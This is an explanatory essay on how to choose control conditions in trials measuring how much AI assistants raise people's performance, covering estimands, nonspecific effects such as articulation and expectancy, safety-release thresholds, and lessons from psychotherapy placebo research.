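# Active control conditions for measuring how much an AI assistant really helps

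## What an uplift trial compares, and what else could explain the difference

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers recruit people, give an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of them, set everyone the same task and compare the scores. Some trials test whether AI makes programmers or lawyers more productive. Others test whether a chatbot would help someone with little training do something dangerous, such as producing a virus, and their results now inform decisions about releasing new models. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run these trials. The trials were most often about biology, and the median trial had 110 participants.

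Uplift is the difference in performance between people given an AI system and comparable people in a stated control condition. It can be zero or negative. The word suggests improvement, and Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer because some trials find none, but it is still in use.

An assistant changes more than the information a person has. People with a chatbot spend the session explaining their problem to it, and they may expect to do better and keep working for longer. If the control group has only a search engine, any of these could produce part of the difference in scores. An active control gives participants a credible activity that matches chosen features of the AI condition, rather than only withholding AI.

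### The basic trial

In the usual design, a computer randomly assigns each participant to one of two groups with equal probability. One group gets the internet and a search engine, and the other gets the same internet access plus one or more AI models. Both groups have the same task and the same time, and graders score the results without knowing who was in which group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 novices in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one done at a computer, which recorded confidence and completion time as well as scores.

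Keeping the control group away from AI is hard because almost anyone can open a chatbot. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug. When participants assigned to work without AI use it anyway, this is called contamination. It usually makes uplift look smaller than it is.

The choice of control also determines what the result means. Another expert pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding tools, so a measured benefit is "always relative to something". Researchers therefore need to settle the estimand before they start, which is the exact effect a trial is meant to estimate, including for whom and compared with what. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a well-scoped claim should fit into one sentence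 that gives the population and task, the AI condition, the size of the change with its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. "AI makes people better at debugging" leaves out most of these details.

Some people who get a chatbot hardly use it. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to the AI group, whether or not a person uses the model. It is the relevant measure for a company deciding whether to buy licences for everyone. The effect among people who actually use the model is a separate quantity, and it can be large even when the intent-to-treat effect is small.

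### Two scores per person, one of them missing

Statisticians describe this comparison in terms of potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score a person would get with the AI model, and Y(0) is the score the same person would get with search alone. The effect of AI on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so one of the two scores is always missing. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of statistical frameworks, presents this as the fundamental problem of causal inference.

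Here are four invented programmers with both scores filled in, as no real trial could do:

| Programmer | Search only, Y(0) | With AI, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 58 | +18 |
| B | 55 | 63 | +8 |
| C | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| D | 75 | 77 | +2 |
| Average | 60 | 66 | +6 |

The average of the individual effects is 6, and so is the difference between the two column averages. This makes trials possible, because researchers can't fill in both columns for one person, but they can estimate each column's average from a different group of people, provided people are assigned to the groups at random. Uplift is then the difference between two average potential outcomes, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the average over everyone in the trial. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide from a network of social scientists, explains that the two groups need not look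 identical. Random assignment doesn't favour either group, and the margin of error accounts for the chance differences that remain. The average doesn't show that programmer C did worse with the AI.

Whether six points is a large difference depends on how widely scores vary. Researchers usually divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically fall from their average, and call the result the effect size. If the standard deviation in a larger trial were 15 points, the effect size would be 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4. If scores also followed a bell-shaped pattern, the average AI user would beat about 66% of the search users. With a standard deviation of 30, the same six points would give an effect size of 0.2. Effect sizes let researchers compare trials that use different scoring scales, but they also need a margin of error. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence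 interval around 0.4 runs from roughly 0 to 0.8.

If the trial is large enough and the effect is solid, random assignment shows that being in the AI group caused the higher scores, but not which part of the AI condition was responsible. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, call the first kind of knowledge causal description and the second causal explanation. One of their examples is a child who knows that flicking the switch turns on the light, without knowing which part of that matters. Another is psychotherapy, which reduces depression but combines conversation, setting, time limits, payment and features that would work as a placebo. An experiment on the whole package does not show which of these parts reduce depression.

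Chat logs can't reliably show how much each ingredient of the assistance contributed to the effect. If people who wrote longer prompts scored higher, the reason may be that careful people write longer prompts and also debug well without help. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Mechanisms* describes the general problem, which is that the researchers randomized the treatment but not the mechanism. To learn what an ingredient contributes, they have to vary that ingredient.

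### What can help during one debugging session

Debugging, or finding and fixing errors in a program, is a good example because programmers in *Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant* (2025) reported it more often than any other use of these models. A student might have a routine that searches a queue for an item but may never stop if the item is missing, because one line decreases the position when it should increase it. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues used this bug and eight others in an experiment with 25 programmers, ten of whom had an AI model (*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, 2025).

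The student knows she was assigned to the AI group, and knowing this may affect her results. An expectancy effect is a change in behaviour or performance caused by what a participant believes the assigned condition will do. Drug trials deal with expectations by giving the control group an identical-looking pill. Psychologists mostly can't do the equivalent because, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Placebo Effect Largely Ignored in Psychological Intervention Studies* explains, people who spend ten hours on a training program know what kind of training they got. Chatbot trials have the same problem. Huang and colleagues left AI out of their invitation and labelled the groups only 1 and 2, but they had to reveal in the instruction sheets who could use a model. Our student may start out hopeful and try harder, while a student in the search group may feel short-changed and give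 up early. Either reaction would widen the gap between the groups.

To get a useful answer, she then has to type out what the routine should do, what it does instead, and when. Programmers often find that explaining a problem this way is enough to solve it. They call it rubber ducking, after the habit of talking to a rubber duck, and six of the developers in *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) recommended it. One remembered a professor who took questions only from students who had first explained their problem to a teddy bear. The articulation effect is the gain from putting a problem into words for a listener, real or imagined, before any useful reply arrives.

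Testimony of this kind is suggestive, but it isn't measurement, and users can't easily tell which part of the interaction helped them. A student in *An Exploratory Study on Upper-Level Computing Students' Use of Large Language Models* (2024) described ChatGPT as a rubber duck that was useful even when it didn't know the next step, but added that it suggested approaches he had not thought of, which a rubber duck can't do. It is also unclear whether a better listener helps. In *Robot Duck Debugging* (Parreira, 2023), 101 people thought aloud while solving problems, some to an attentive robot and some to a giant rubber duck, and the robot brought no improvement over the duck. Because everyone talked, the study compared the two listeners but didn't measure how much talking itself helped.

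While writing her message, the student may also start to reason that if the item isn't at this position, the routine should move to the next one, so the position should increase, but this line decreases it. The self-explanation effect is the gain in understanding or performance from explaining something to oneself. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a research summary for teachers, contrasts self-explanation with receiving an explanation from someone else.

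Self-explanation and articulation often happen in the same chat message, but either can happen without the other. A user can describe symptoms to a listener without working out their cause, or work out the cause silently and alone. Ericsson and Simon, in *How to Study Thinking*, similarly distinguish thinking aloud, which need not change the course of a person's thoughts, from explaining those thoughts, which may make them more coherent. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, participants who thought aloud scored about the same on a reasoning test as a control group. So a control group that only talks while it works may not reproduce the explaining that the AI group does.

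The chat format may also push her to break the problem into parts, such as whether the loop starts in the right place, whether the position moves the right way, and whether anything makes the loop stop. If she does this because chatting proceeds one question at a time, a worksheet might have helped as much. But if a question from the model led her to look at the right line, that help counts as part of the model's effect.

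The model's reply may point to the faulty line, ask a good question, or rewrite the whole routine. The model contribution is the part of uplift that comes from information, questions or work that the model itself supplies. Handing work over to the model is a special case, because the program can improve while the student learns nothing. In the AI group of Huang and colleagues, less experienced programmers used the model's output ten times on average, and experienced ones about once. These figures only illustrate a pattern, because the group had ten people and used a small model that current ones far surpass. Whether handed-over work should count depends on the estimand. A trial about education probably shouldn't count it, but a trial about dangerous capabilities probably should, because an attacker needs the result and doesn't have to learn how to produce it.

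Finally, she may stay at the task longer because a conversation is less lonely than search results. In the hardware-debugging case study *WIP* (2026), a user named Daniel found the model's descriptions of components accurate, and also agreed that it reduced his frustration and gave him more confidence. The descriptions and the change in how he felt could both have helped him, and his sessions provide no way to separate their effects.

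### Ingredients that do harm

Any of these ingredients can hurt performance. The student may stop thinking once an answer is on the way, or follow bad advice. Huang and colleagues saw programmers get caught in "hallucination loops", in which the model proposed a wrong fix, the check failed, and the programmer went back for another wrong fix. In their small sample, the group without AI solved more of the tasks correctly. Putting things into words can also hurt performance. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) interrupted people who were working on insight problems, which are solved by a sudden change of view. Those who had to describe their strategies solved fewer problems than those who did something unrelated.

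This matters for the arithmetic. A nonspecific effect is any part of uplift that a session with the same form but no useful model content would also produce. Write Y(s) for a person's score in such a session. Then

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = (E[Y(1)] − E[Y(s)]) + (E[Y(s)] − E[Y(0)])

where the first bracket is the model contribution and the second is the nonspecific effect. Return to the uplift of 6 points. The model might have contributed all 6. It might have contributed 1, with 5 coming from the form of the session. Or the form might have added 9 while bad advice took away 3. A trial with only a search group returns 6 every time.

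The brackets always sum to the total, but the ingredients don't necessarily have fixed shares of it. EGAP warns that the effects of several causes need not add up to 100%. If the model's answer was good only because the student wrote a precise question, removing either the question or the answer would eliminate the gain. The formula attributes the whole gain to the model because the comparison session already includes the writing. An experiment that gave everyone the model and varied how carefully they wrote would attribute the same gain to the writing.

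### Names for the controls

Estimating Y(s) requires a group that has the session without the useful content, and an active control provides one. In medicine, the term can also mean an existing treatment, in contrast to a placebo, as in *Strengthening the ethical assessment of placebo-controlled surgical trials*. Psychologists use it more loosely, alongside "attention control" and "placebo control", for an activity that imitates the treatment without its supposed active ingredient.

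Psychotherapy researchers use the term "common factors" for ingredients that most psychotherapies share, such as attention, a credible rationale and a good working relationship. They call a control "structurally equivalent" when it matches the treatment in time, format, training, attention and freedom to discuss the problem. A control group that gets ten minutes of instruction when the AI group gets four hours is not structurally equivalent.

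Two further conditions separate the effect of writing prompts from the effect of receiving content. A content-free responder is a chat partner that encourages the user to go on but supplies no task information. The student still writes her message and gets a reply like "What happens on the next pass through the loop?", but the question must come from a fixed list and not from a reading of her code. In a yoked control, participants receive fixed model output produced for someone else, so they get content without writing the prompts.

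*Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* notes that less stringent control conditions lead to larger effect sizes. In *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013) argue that even an active control permits a causal conclusion about the treatment itself only if both groups expect the same improvement, and that almost no psychological studies meet this condition.

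### When the grader is the problem

Self-explanation and articulation change how the user thinks, but the way the work is graded can also distort the results. AI models write fluent, orderly prose, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists superficial fluency and verbosity among the ways AI can raise scores without improving the skill the trial is supposed to measure. Hiding the group labels from graders doesn't solve this, because they can still see the style. A content-free responder doesn't solve it either, because its users write in their own words. Comparing them with AI users would count the extra marks for style as part of the model's contribution.

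Debugging trials can keep elegant wording from affecting the scores. Huang and colleagues ran every proposed fix through a program that proves mathematically whether the code meets its specification. A trial that asks for a written plan has no such checker, so its graders need a list of specific steps to mark right or wrong.

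## Choosing the question the control group must answer

*Should we reconsider the routine use of placebo controls in clinical research?* (Avins, Cherkin and colleagues, 2012) describes two hypothetical doctors who test the same supplement for insomnia. Patients sleep equally well on the supplement and on a placebo, and both groups sleep better than patients who get only the usual care. Dr Smith compares the supplement with the placebo and rejects it. Dr Jones compares it with usual care and starts prescribing it. Neither doctor has made a mistake, because Smith tested whether the substance itself improves sleep, while Jones tested whether her patients sleep better when they take it.

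The uplift measured in a trial can similarly depend on what the control group gets. Suppose programmers score 60 points on average with search alone, 63 in a matched session without useful model content, 65 with the best AI model already available, and 66 with a new model. The new model's uplift is then 6 points over search alone, 3 over the matched session, and 1 over the best available model. All three numbers are correct, but each is misleading to someone who needed a different comparison.

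### Three comparisons

In the table, Y(1) is still a person's score with the new model. Y(s) is their score in the matched session, Y(r) is their score with their realistic alternatives (whatever they would use if they didn't get the new model), and Y(b) is their score with the best existing model.

| Question | What the control group gets | Estimand | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes if people gain access to this model? | Their realistic alternatives (here, search) | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(r)] | 6 |
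| What does the model's content add? | A matched session without useful model content | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(s)] | 3 |
| What does this model add to those already available? | The best existing model | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(b)] | 1 |

Realistic alternatives are harder to define than they appear in the table. One programmer has a senior colleague at the next desk, and another has a search engine and an old textbook. Medical researchers face the same problem with "usual care", which varies between patients, clinics and years. Turner, Huntley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions* that standardising usual care may make the result less applicable to everyday practice. A search-only control represents realistic alternatives well only if people would otherwise use search.

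For anyone who already uses a good chatbot, the realistic alternative to a new model is an existing one, so two rows of the table become equivalent. They remain different when people can't or won't use the best model. For example, a hospital may ban outside chatbots, or the best proprietary model may refuse an attacker's requests.

Comparisons with existing models matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that releasing one adds little risk if it only offers what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and that most evaluations still don't check this systematically.

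Even after choosing the control, researchers have to specify what people start from. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, which experts then graded. The researchers estimated "generative uplift", where people use the model to write a plan from scratch, separately from "revisionist uplift", where they use it to improve a plan they wrote the day before with a search engine. In at least one domain the two effects went in opposite directions. No group revised its plans without the model, so the revisionist estimate includes whatever a second day of work would have added anyway.

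The word "uplift" doesn't show which comparison someone has in mind. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute associates it with misuse by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model.

### Pragmatic and explanatory trials

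Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Schwartz and Lellouch (1967) argued in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* that researchers were designing trials without deciding which of two different problems they wanted to solve. A pragmatic trial helps someone choose between treatments as people would use them in practice, while an explanatory trial tests a hypothesis about how a treatment works.

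In *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* (James Lind Library, 2016), Merrick Zwarenstein retells an example in which some cancer patients get radiotherapy alone, while others first spend 30 days on a drug meant to make the tumour more sensitive to radiation. When the radiotherapy-only patients should start depends on what the researchers want to know. If they want to know whether the drug sensitises tumours, these patients should wait until day 31, so that the two groups differ only in the drug. But if they want to know which plan is better for patients, the radiotherapy-only group should start at once, because doctors would have no reason to make them wait.

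A chat session without useful content is a control like the 30-day wait. The session isolates what the model's content adds, but hardly anyone would choose it over a search engine. Comparisons with realistic alternatives are pragmatic, as are most comparisons with the best existing model.

Still, giving the control group an existing model controls for most nonspecific effects, because both groups write prompts and expect help from AI, though participants who know which model is new may expect more from it. Avins and colleagues imagine a similar case in medicine, in which a treatment called "obecalp" ("placebo" spelled backwards) beats usual care and becomes the standard. Anyone who later tests a drug against that standard is unintentionally running a placebo-controlled trial.

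Trying to serve both purposes at once can fail. In 1986 two research groups published trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in heart-attack patients. The ISAM trial had 1,700 patients, a placebo, strict entry criteria and detailed measurements of damage to the heart muscle. It found no statistically significant difference in its main outcome, death within 21 days. The GISSI trial had 11,806 patients in coronary care units across Italy, no placebo and very little data collection. Within 21 days, 10.7% of its streptokinase group had died, compared with 13% of its control group. According to the James Lind Library article, ISAM's costly focus on mechanism left it too small to guide treatment. That seems fair as a point about budgets, but it isn't an argument against placebos, since a placebo-controlled trial as large as GISSI might have found the same reduction in deaths.

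One trial can sometimes serve both the pragmatic and the explanatory aim. Glasziou (2023) suggests placing an explanatory sub-study inside a pragmatic main trial. For AI, that could mean comparing the model with search in a large trial and giving a smaller group the matched session.

An expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health concluded that many arguments about control groups are really arguments about a trial's purpose (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019, *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*). For example, a reviewer who wants a placebo group instead of usual care may think she is asking for more rigour, when she is asking for a trial that answers a different question. The panel agreed unanimously that the most important thing about a control is how well it fits the trial's primary purpose.

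### Whether expectancy and articulation count as uplift

Researchers can treat expectancy effects as a confound to remove or as part of how people really use AI. Paskov and colleagues consider this the central choice in interpreting these effects. The same choice arises with articulation effects.

The case for counting these effects is that the person who benefits has no reason to care where the benefit came from. In many trials of acupuncture for pain, real and sham acupuncture do about equally well, and both beat usual care. Avins and colleagues argue that requiring treatments to beat a placebo would take acupuncture away from patients who get relief from it. By the same logic, if a chatbot licence leads programmers to write clear bug descriptions they would never otherwise have written, their employer gets better software.

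On the other hand, a company may be paying for an AI assistant when a worksheet or a rubber duck might prompt the same descriptions for free. Avins and colleagues raise similar worries about medicine, where manufacturers would welcome weaker controls because more ineffective products would pass. They add that little is known about how long placebo effects last. Enthusiasm for a new AI tool could also fade, and a short trial would include its full initial effect in the measured benefit.

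Both sides have a point, and two facts about the ingredient can usually settle which one applies. An ingredient belongs in a pragmatic estimate of uplift, even though it isn't part of the model contribution, if it accompanies the model in ordinary use and would be missing or weaker without the model. Excitement that came from the trial's recruitment email fails the first condition, and explanations that programmers already give each other every morning fail the second.

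Dangerous-capability trials need the same two tests. An attacker who types out a plan for a chatbot, and notices a missing step before any reply arrives, has gained something. But withholding the model prevents that gain only if he would not have explained the plan anyway, to an accomplice, in a notebook or to a different chatbot. Let q be the share of attackers who would have done so. If articulation accounts for the whole nonspecific effect, and helps these attackers as much as it helps the others, then withholding the model prevents an average gain of

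(E[Y(1)] − E[Y(s)]) + (1 − q)(E[Y(s)] − E[Y(0)])

where Y(0) is the score with search alone. With the invented scores this is 3 + (1 − q) × 3. If no attacker would have explained the plan, withholding the model prevents the full 6 points. If all of them would have, it prevents 3, and if a third of them would have, it prevents 5. So the search-only control and the matched session give the two ends of a range. Where the truth lies within it depends on how attackers work, and a trial with student volunteers can't measure that.

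Researchers have to state and defend an assumption about attackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that they derive their notion of uplift from an explicit risk model, an account of who might cause harm and how.

If the question isn't stated, the trial rules can introduce an unstated assumption. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, control participants could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers also prohibited email, messaging and any other way of asking for outside help. The AI group could explain problems to a chatbot and was trained to use it. This control is reasonable for an isolated novice but too weak for one who could ask a knowledgeable friend.

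### A model that asks good questions

Suppose the model's only response to the debugging student's search routine is the question, "What happens to the position when the item isn't in the queue?" She works through the loop, sees that the position moves the wrong way, and fixes the line herself. She does all the explaining, but she had already been looking at the code for twenty minutes without asking herself that question.

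If the decision is whether to give students this model, the whole gain counts, provided they wouldn't have come across the question some other way. Estimating the model's contribution is harder, because a matched session must also prompt the student. Suppose the control group gets stock questions such as "What does the next line do?" If that group does just as well, the model's choice of question added nothing, and a printed card could replace it. If the model group does better, the difference is the value of a question that fits this code at this moment, which counts as the model's contribution even though no reply contained a fact or a fix.

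Researchers can easily erase this difference by accident. If the person who writes the stock questions knows where the bug is, "Have you checked what happens when the item is missing?" may end up on the list. The control then contains the help that the trial was supposed to measure, so the model looks useless.

An assistant's good questions also complicate safety reviews. If the assistant only asked questions, a reviewer searching the chat logs for hazardous information would find none, even though the questions might have helped the user get much further. Even if a similar checklist is public, the assistant may still have helped, because attackers would otherwise have to find the checklist and know which item applied to their problem.

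### Which error costs more

Freedland and colleagues call the improvement a control produces by itself its "formidability". Almost anything looks effective next to a control that produces none, so using one overstates the benefit in a product trial and the danger in a dangerous-capability trial.

How formidable the control should be depends on which mistake would be worse. According to the panel's report, a very formidable control in the early stages of research on a new therapy can lead researchers to abandon a promising idea. In later stages, when health services are about to act on the results, a weak control can lead them to adopt a useless therapy. Someone buying AI licences is also about to act on the results, and so should want a strong control.

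For someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, missing a real effect is usually worse than overestimating one. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if uplift reaches 5 points. With the invented scores, uplift is 6 points against a search-only control, which would trigger the safeguards, but only 3 against a matched session, which would not. If attackers would explain their plans only to an AI, the matched session gives false reassurance, because it subtracts the gain from explaining, which they would get only through the model.

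Search-only controls are more useful in safety trials than their reputation suggests, because the measured difference includes everything that access to the model could add. A precise result near zero is therefore good evidence that access adds little for people like the participants. This inference can fail if the chat format itself hurts performance, since that harm could hide the benefit of useful content. A large result is ambiguous and needs a stricter comparison. Without one, a developer might withhold a useful model because of a gain that a notebook would also provide.

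Comparing each new model with the best existing one can give false reassurance when small gains accumulate. If each model adds 4 points to the one before, no single gain reaches a 5-point limit, but after five releases people score 20 points higher. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. A developer can guard against it by also comparing each new model with a fixed reference, such as search without AI. The existing model also has to be one that attackers could use, which rules out a proprietary model that refuses their requests.

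The rule for declaring uplift can bias the result as much as the control can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company threshold that refers to "material uplift" beyond public tools without defining "material". Gupta and colleagues define the term by requiring a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring range in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. Only the radiological plans met this standard, although experts rated some of the model's instructions as expert-level in all four domains.

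Requiring both comparisons to show an effect helps prevent false alarms, but an attacker needs only one way of using the model that works. Suppose each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two are independent. A model that helps with both tasks would then meet the standard only 64% of the time, and a model that helps with just one would almost never meet it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a similarly strict standard, recommending a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's impact. That is sensible for claims that AI makes people better at their jobs, but too strict a condition for taking a danger seriously.

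Schwartz and Lellouch's approach to pragmatic trials fits release decisions better. They would design the trial to avoid recommending the worse treatment, because a doctor can pick either of two equally effective treatments without harming anybody. Likewise, releasing a model that adds no danger does no harm of this kind, so the study should be designed to avoid releasing one that adds a lot. The developer can set the largest tolerable uplift in advance and clear the model only if the whole confidence interval falls below it. With a limit of 5 points, an estimated uplift of 2 with an interval from −3 to 7 is not statistically significant, but the model still isn't cleared because the interval extends above 5.

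No control condition corrects for participants who use AI badly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, yet the models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. More skilled users could presumably get more out of the same models. Researchers should therefore specify whether they want to estimate how much AI helps people as they use it now or as they may use it a few years after release.

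### From the decision to the control

1. **Write down the decision and who will make it.** Examples are buying licences, releasing a model, or claiming in public that a model's explanations improve debugging. If the trial has several purposes, pick the primary one.

2. **Work out what people would use if the decision went the other way.** For a company without AI this may be search and colleagues. For attackers it may be another model that they can already download.

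3. **Put the estimand in one sentence,** including how skilled the users are with AI.

4. **Choose the primary control from that sentence.** For a decision about access, use the realistic alternatives. For a claim about the model's content, use a matched session. For a decision about replacing a model or adding one to the market, use the best existing model that the same people could really use. Avins and colleagues allow an exception to the pragmatic choice: if disappointed control participants are likely to drop out or to seek other help, a credible placebo may be worth having even in a pragmatic trial.

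5. **Decide which error would cost more,** and set the largest tolerable uplift, or the smallest worthwhile one, before collecting data.

6. **If the right control is impossible, look for another that fits the same estimand.** If there isn't one, Freedland and colleagues advise reconsidering whether the trial is feasible at all, because a more convenient control would leave the original question unanswered.

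## What psychotherapy trials learned about placebo controls

Psychotherapy researchers have been trying for more than half a century to build something like the matched session, to learn whether a therapy's techniques help patients or whether an hour a week with a sympathetic listener would help just as much. They still disagree, but their trials provide a lot of evidence about how much the choice of control can change a result.

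Placebo controls are harder to design for psychotherapy than for drugs. A patient who gets a sugar pill still sees a doctor, takes something twice a day and hopes to recover, so only the drug is missing. A patient who gets therapy without its techniques still talks about her problem to somebody who pays attention, and she still hopes that this will help. If attention, hope and conversation relieve depression, this placebo is a treatment. But if the researchers remove those as well, she will notice that she isn't getting therapy.

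A therapist also always knows whether she is using the techniques, whereas a doctor can hand over a sugar pill without knowing what it is. Locher, Gaab and Blease (2018) argue in *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* that borrowing the placebo from medicine creates serious conceptual and practical problems for psychology. Researchers have tried placebo controls anyway, under many names. *Employing open/hidden administration in psychotherapy research* lists "supportive therapy", "nondirective therapy", "common factor control" and "modest contact", among others.

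### The Dodo bird verdict

In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig noticed that psychoanalysts, Christian Scientists and doctors who practised "persuasion" could all point to patients who had recovered, although their explanations contradicted one another. He opened his paper with the Dodo's ruling on a race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes." He wondered whether the factors "alleged to be operating", as *Psychotherapy: A World of Meanings* quotes him, were really responsible for the recoveries. Perhaps the treatments worked through things they shared, such as a coherent theory, the therapist's personality or the release of emotion.

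He had no trials showing that the treatments worked equally well, and he assumed it for the sake of argument, as Sanders (2026) points out in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, a doctoral thesis on this dispute. In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck made the question more urgent by presenting data in which patients in psychoanalytic and eclectic therapies improved about as often as people do without treatment. Controlled trials followed, and in 1975 Lester Luborsky and colleagues reviewed those that compared one therapy with another. They concluded that all the therapies were about equally effective and quoted the Dodo's line as their verdict.

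Meanwhile, in *Persuasion and Healing*, the psychiatrist Jerome Frank had described four possible shared ingredients: a trusting relationship with the therapist, a setting that people associate with healing, a rationale that explains the symptoms, and a procedure that follows from the rationale. The rationale didn't have to be true, as long as it helped patients see their symptoms in a way that let them feel and function better.

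The psychologist Bruce Wampold later developed this into the contextual model. According to *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence*, therapy in this model works through an empathic relationship, the hope that a plausible explanation creates, and the healthy actions that the therapy gets people to take. Wampold contrasts it with a "medical model", in which specific techniques treat specific disorders. If the contextual model is right and therapy works partly because therapist and patient both believe in it, then a placebo control that neither of them believes in will do worse than the therapy even if the therapy's techniques are useless.

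Recent evidence hasn't much changed the case for the Dodo's verdict. Sanders pooled head-to-head trials of therapies for adults with diagnosed disorders, and found an average difference of 0.15 standard deviations between cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and other families of therapy. Two versions of CBT differed by 0.24. So knowing a therapy's family doesn't help much in predicting how well it works. Sanders also averaged the differences between all pairs of therapies, ignoring which one did better, and got 0.27. That figure is hard to interpret, because chance alone would produce an average of about 0.2 in trials of identical therapies with 30 people per group. But a separate test without this problem also found differences among individual therapies.

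Small differences can be important. By the conversion Sanders uses, a difference of 0.20 means that about one more person has a better outcome for every nine who get the better therapy instead of the worse one, which would matter to a national health service.

### The case for specific ingredients

Even if therapies produced exactly equal outcomes, that wouldn't show that they work in the same way. DeRubeis, Brotman and Gibbons make this point against the common-factors view in *A Conceptual and Methodological Analysis of the Nonspecifics Argument*. Similarly, two chatbots might raise debugging scores by the same amount, one by rewriting the faulty code and the other by asking good questions. The equal scores wouldn't show that the code and the questions were irrelevant.

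Supporters of common factors also point out that patients who have a good relationship with their therapist tend to improve more. DeRubeis and colleagues consider this weak evidence too, because recovering may well make a patient like her therapist more. They add that for four mental disorders there is a therapy whose benefits come from the mechanism its theory describes.

Measures too coarse to detect differences could also make different therapies look alike. *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent* lists this among several proposed explanations for the equal results. Another is that the therapies share more content than their names suggest. According to *The first session is the one that counts*, researchers still don't know whether therapies work through common factors, specific ones, both, or an interaction between them, which seems right. The verdict is decent evidence against the claim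 that one school of therapy has found the only thing that works, but much weaker evidence about what benefit would remain without any of the techniques.

### What makes something a placebo

In the 1980s the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum offered a definition of placebo that doesn't require the treatment to be inert. Every treatment comes with a theory about why it works. The treatment's characteristic factors are the parts that produce the improvement according to that theory, and its incidental factors are all the other parts. A treatment is a placebo for a given disorder if none of its characteristic factors helps with that disorder. Patients may still improve a great deal because of the incidental factors.

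On this definition, whether an ingredient is a placebo depends on the theory of how the therapy works. Warm, attentive listening is incidental in a therapy that works by gradually exposing people to spiders. It is characteristic in the therapy of Carl Rogers, who thought that this kind of listening was what helped people. Listening can therefore serve as a placebo in a trial of the exposure therapy, but not in a trial of Rogers's therapy.

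AI assistants raise the same difficulty. In a product that answers questions, the model's replies are characteristic and the effort of typing a question is incidental, so a content-free responder would be a placebo. But if the product is a tutor that gets students to explain their reasoning, typing out that reasoning is characteristic. The same responder would then be a simpler version of the tutor, and if the two performed equally well in a trial, that would mean the simpler version works.

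The psychologist Irving Kirsch objected in 1978 to the idea of a psychotherapy placebo. He argued that if a placebo is a treatment that works for reasons nobody understands, then psychotherapy itself qualifies. His example was systematic desensitization, in which patients relax while gradually facing something they fear. Psychologists had given at least three successive explanations of why it worked. Kirsch also observed that "yesterday's placebo sometimes does become today's treatment", and *The reasons for its effectiveness, however, remain in dispute*, a tribute to his work, gives interpersonal therapy as an example. It began as a control condition and is now a standard treatment for depression.

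Kirsch, Wampold and Kelley later put the objection as a reductio. In medicine, they wrote, placebo effects are effects that don't come from the physical properties of the treatment. No effect of psychotherapy comes from physical properties, so all of them would be placebo effects. *Psychotherapy and Placebos* replies that the everyday medical use of "placebo" is too inconsistent to support this conclusion, and that science often has to replace everyday categories with better ones. Grünbaum's definition avoids the reductio because it doesn't mention physical properties, but it only helps researchers who can say which ingredients they think produce the effect.

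### Waiting lists may make the treatment look better

The simplest alternative to a placebo is to make the control group wait. Patients on a waiting list get the therapy when the trial is over, which seems fair to them and costs little. It also produces large effects. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, pooled 333 trials with 41,480 participants, and compared those that used waiting lists with those that used usual care. All the figures here are effect sizes:

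| | Waiting-list trials | Usual-care trials |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy group compared with control group | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Improvement within the control group | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Improvement within the therapy group | 1.52 | 1.44 |

Patients who got therapy improved about equally in both kinds of trial, but people on waiting lists improved much less than people in usual care. The overall gap between 0.95 and 0.63 remained when the researchers adjusted for differences between the trials and for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The gap between the two kinds of control group also remained in most checks, but not after the adjustment for publication bias.

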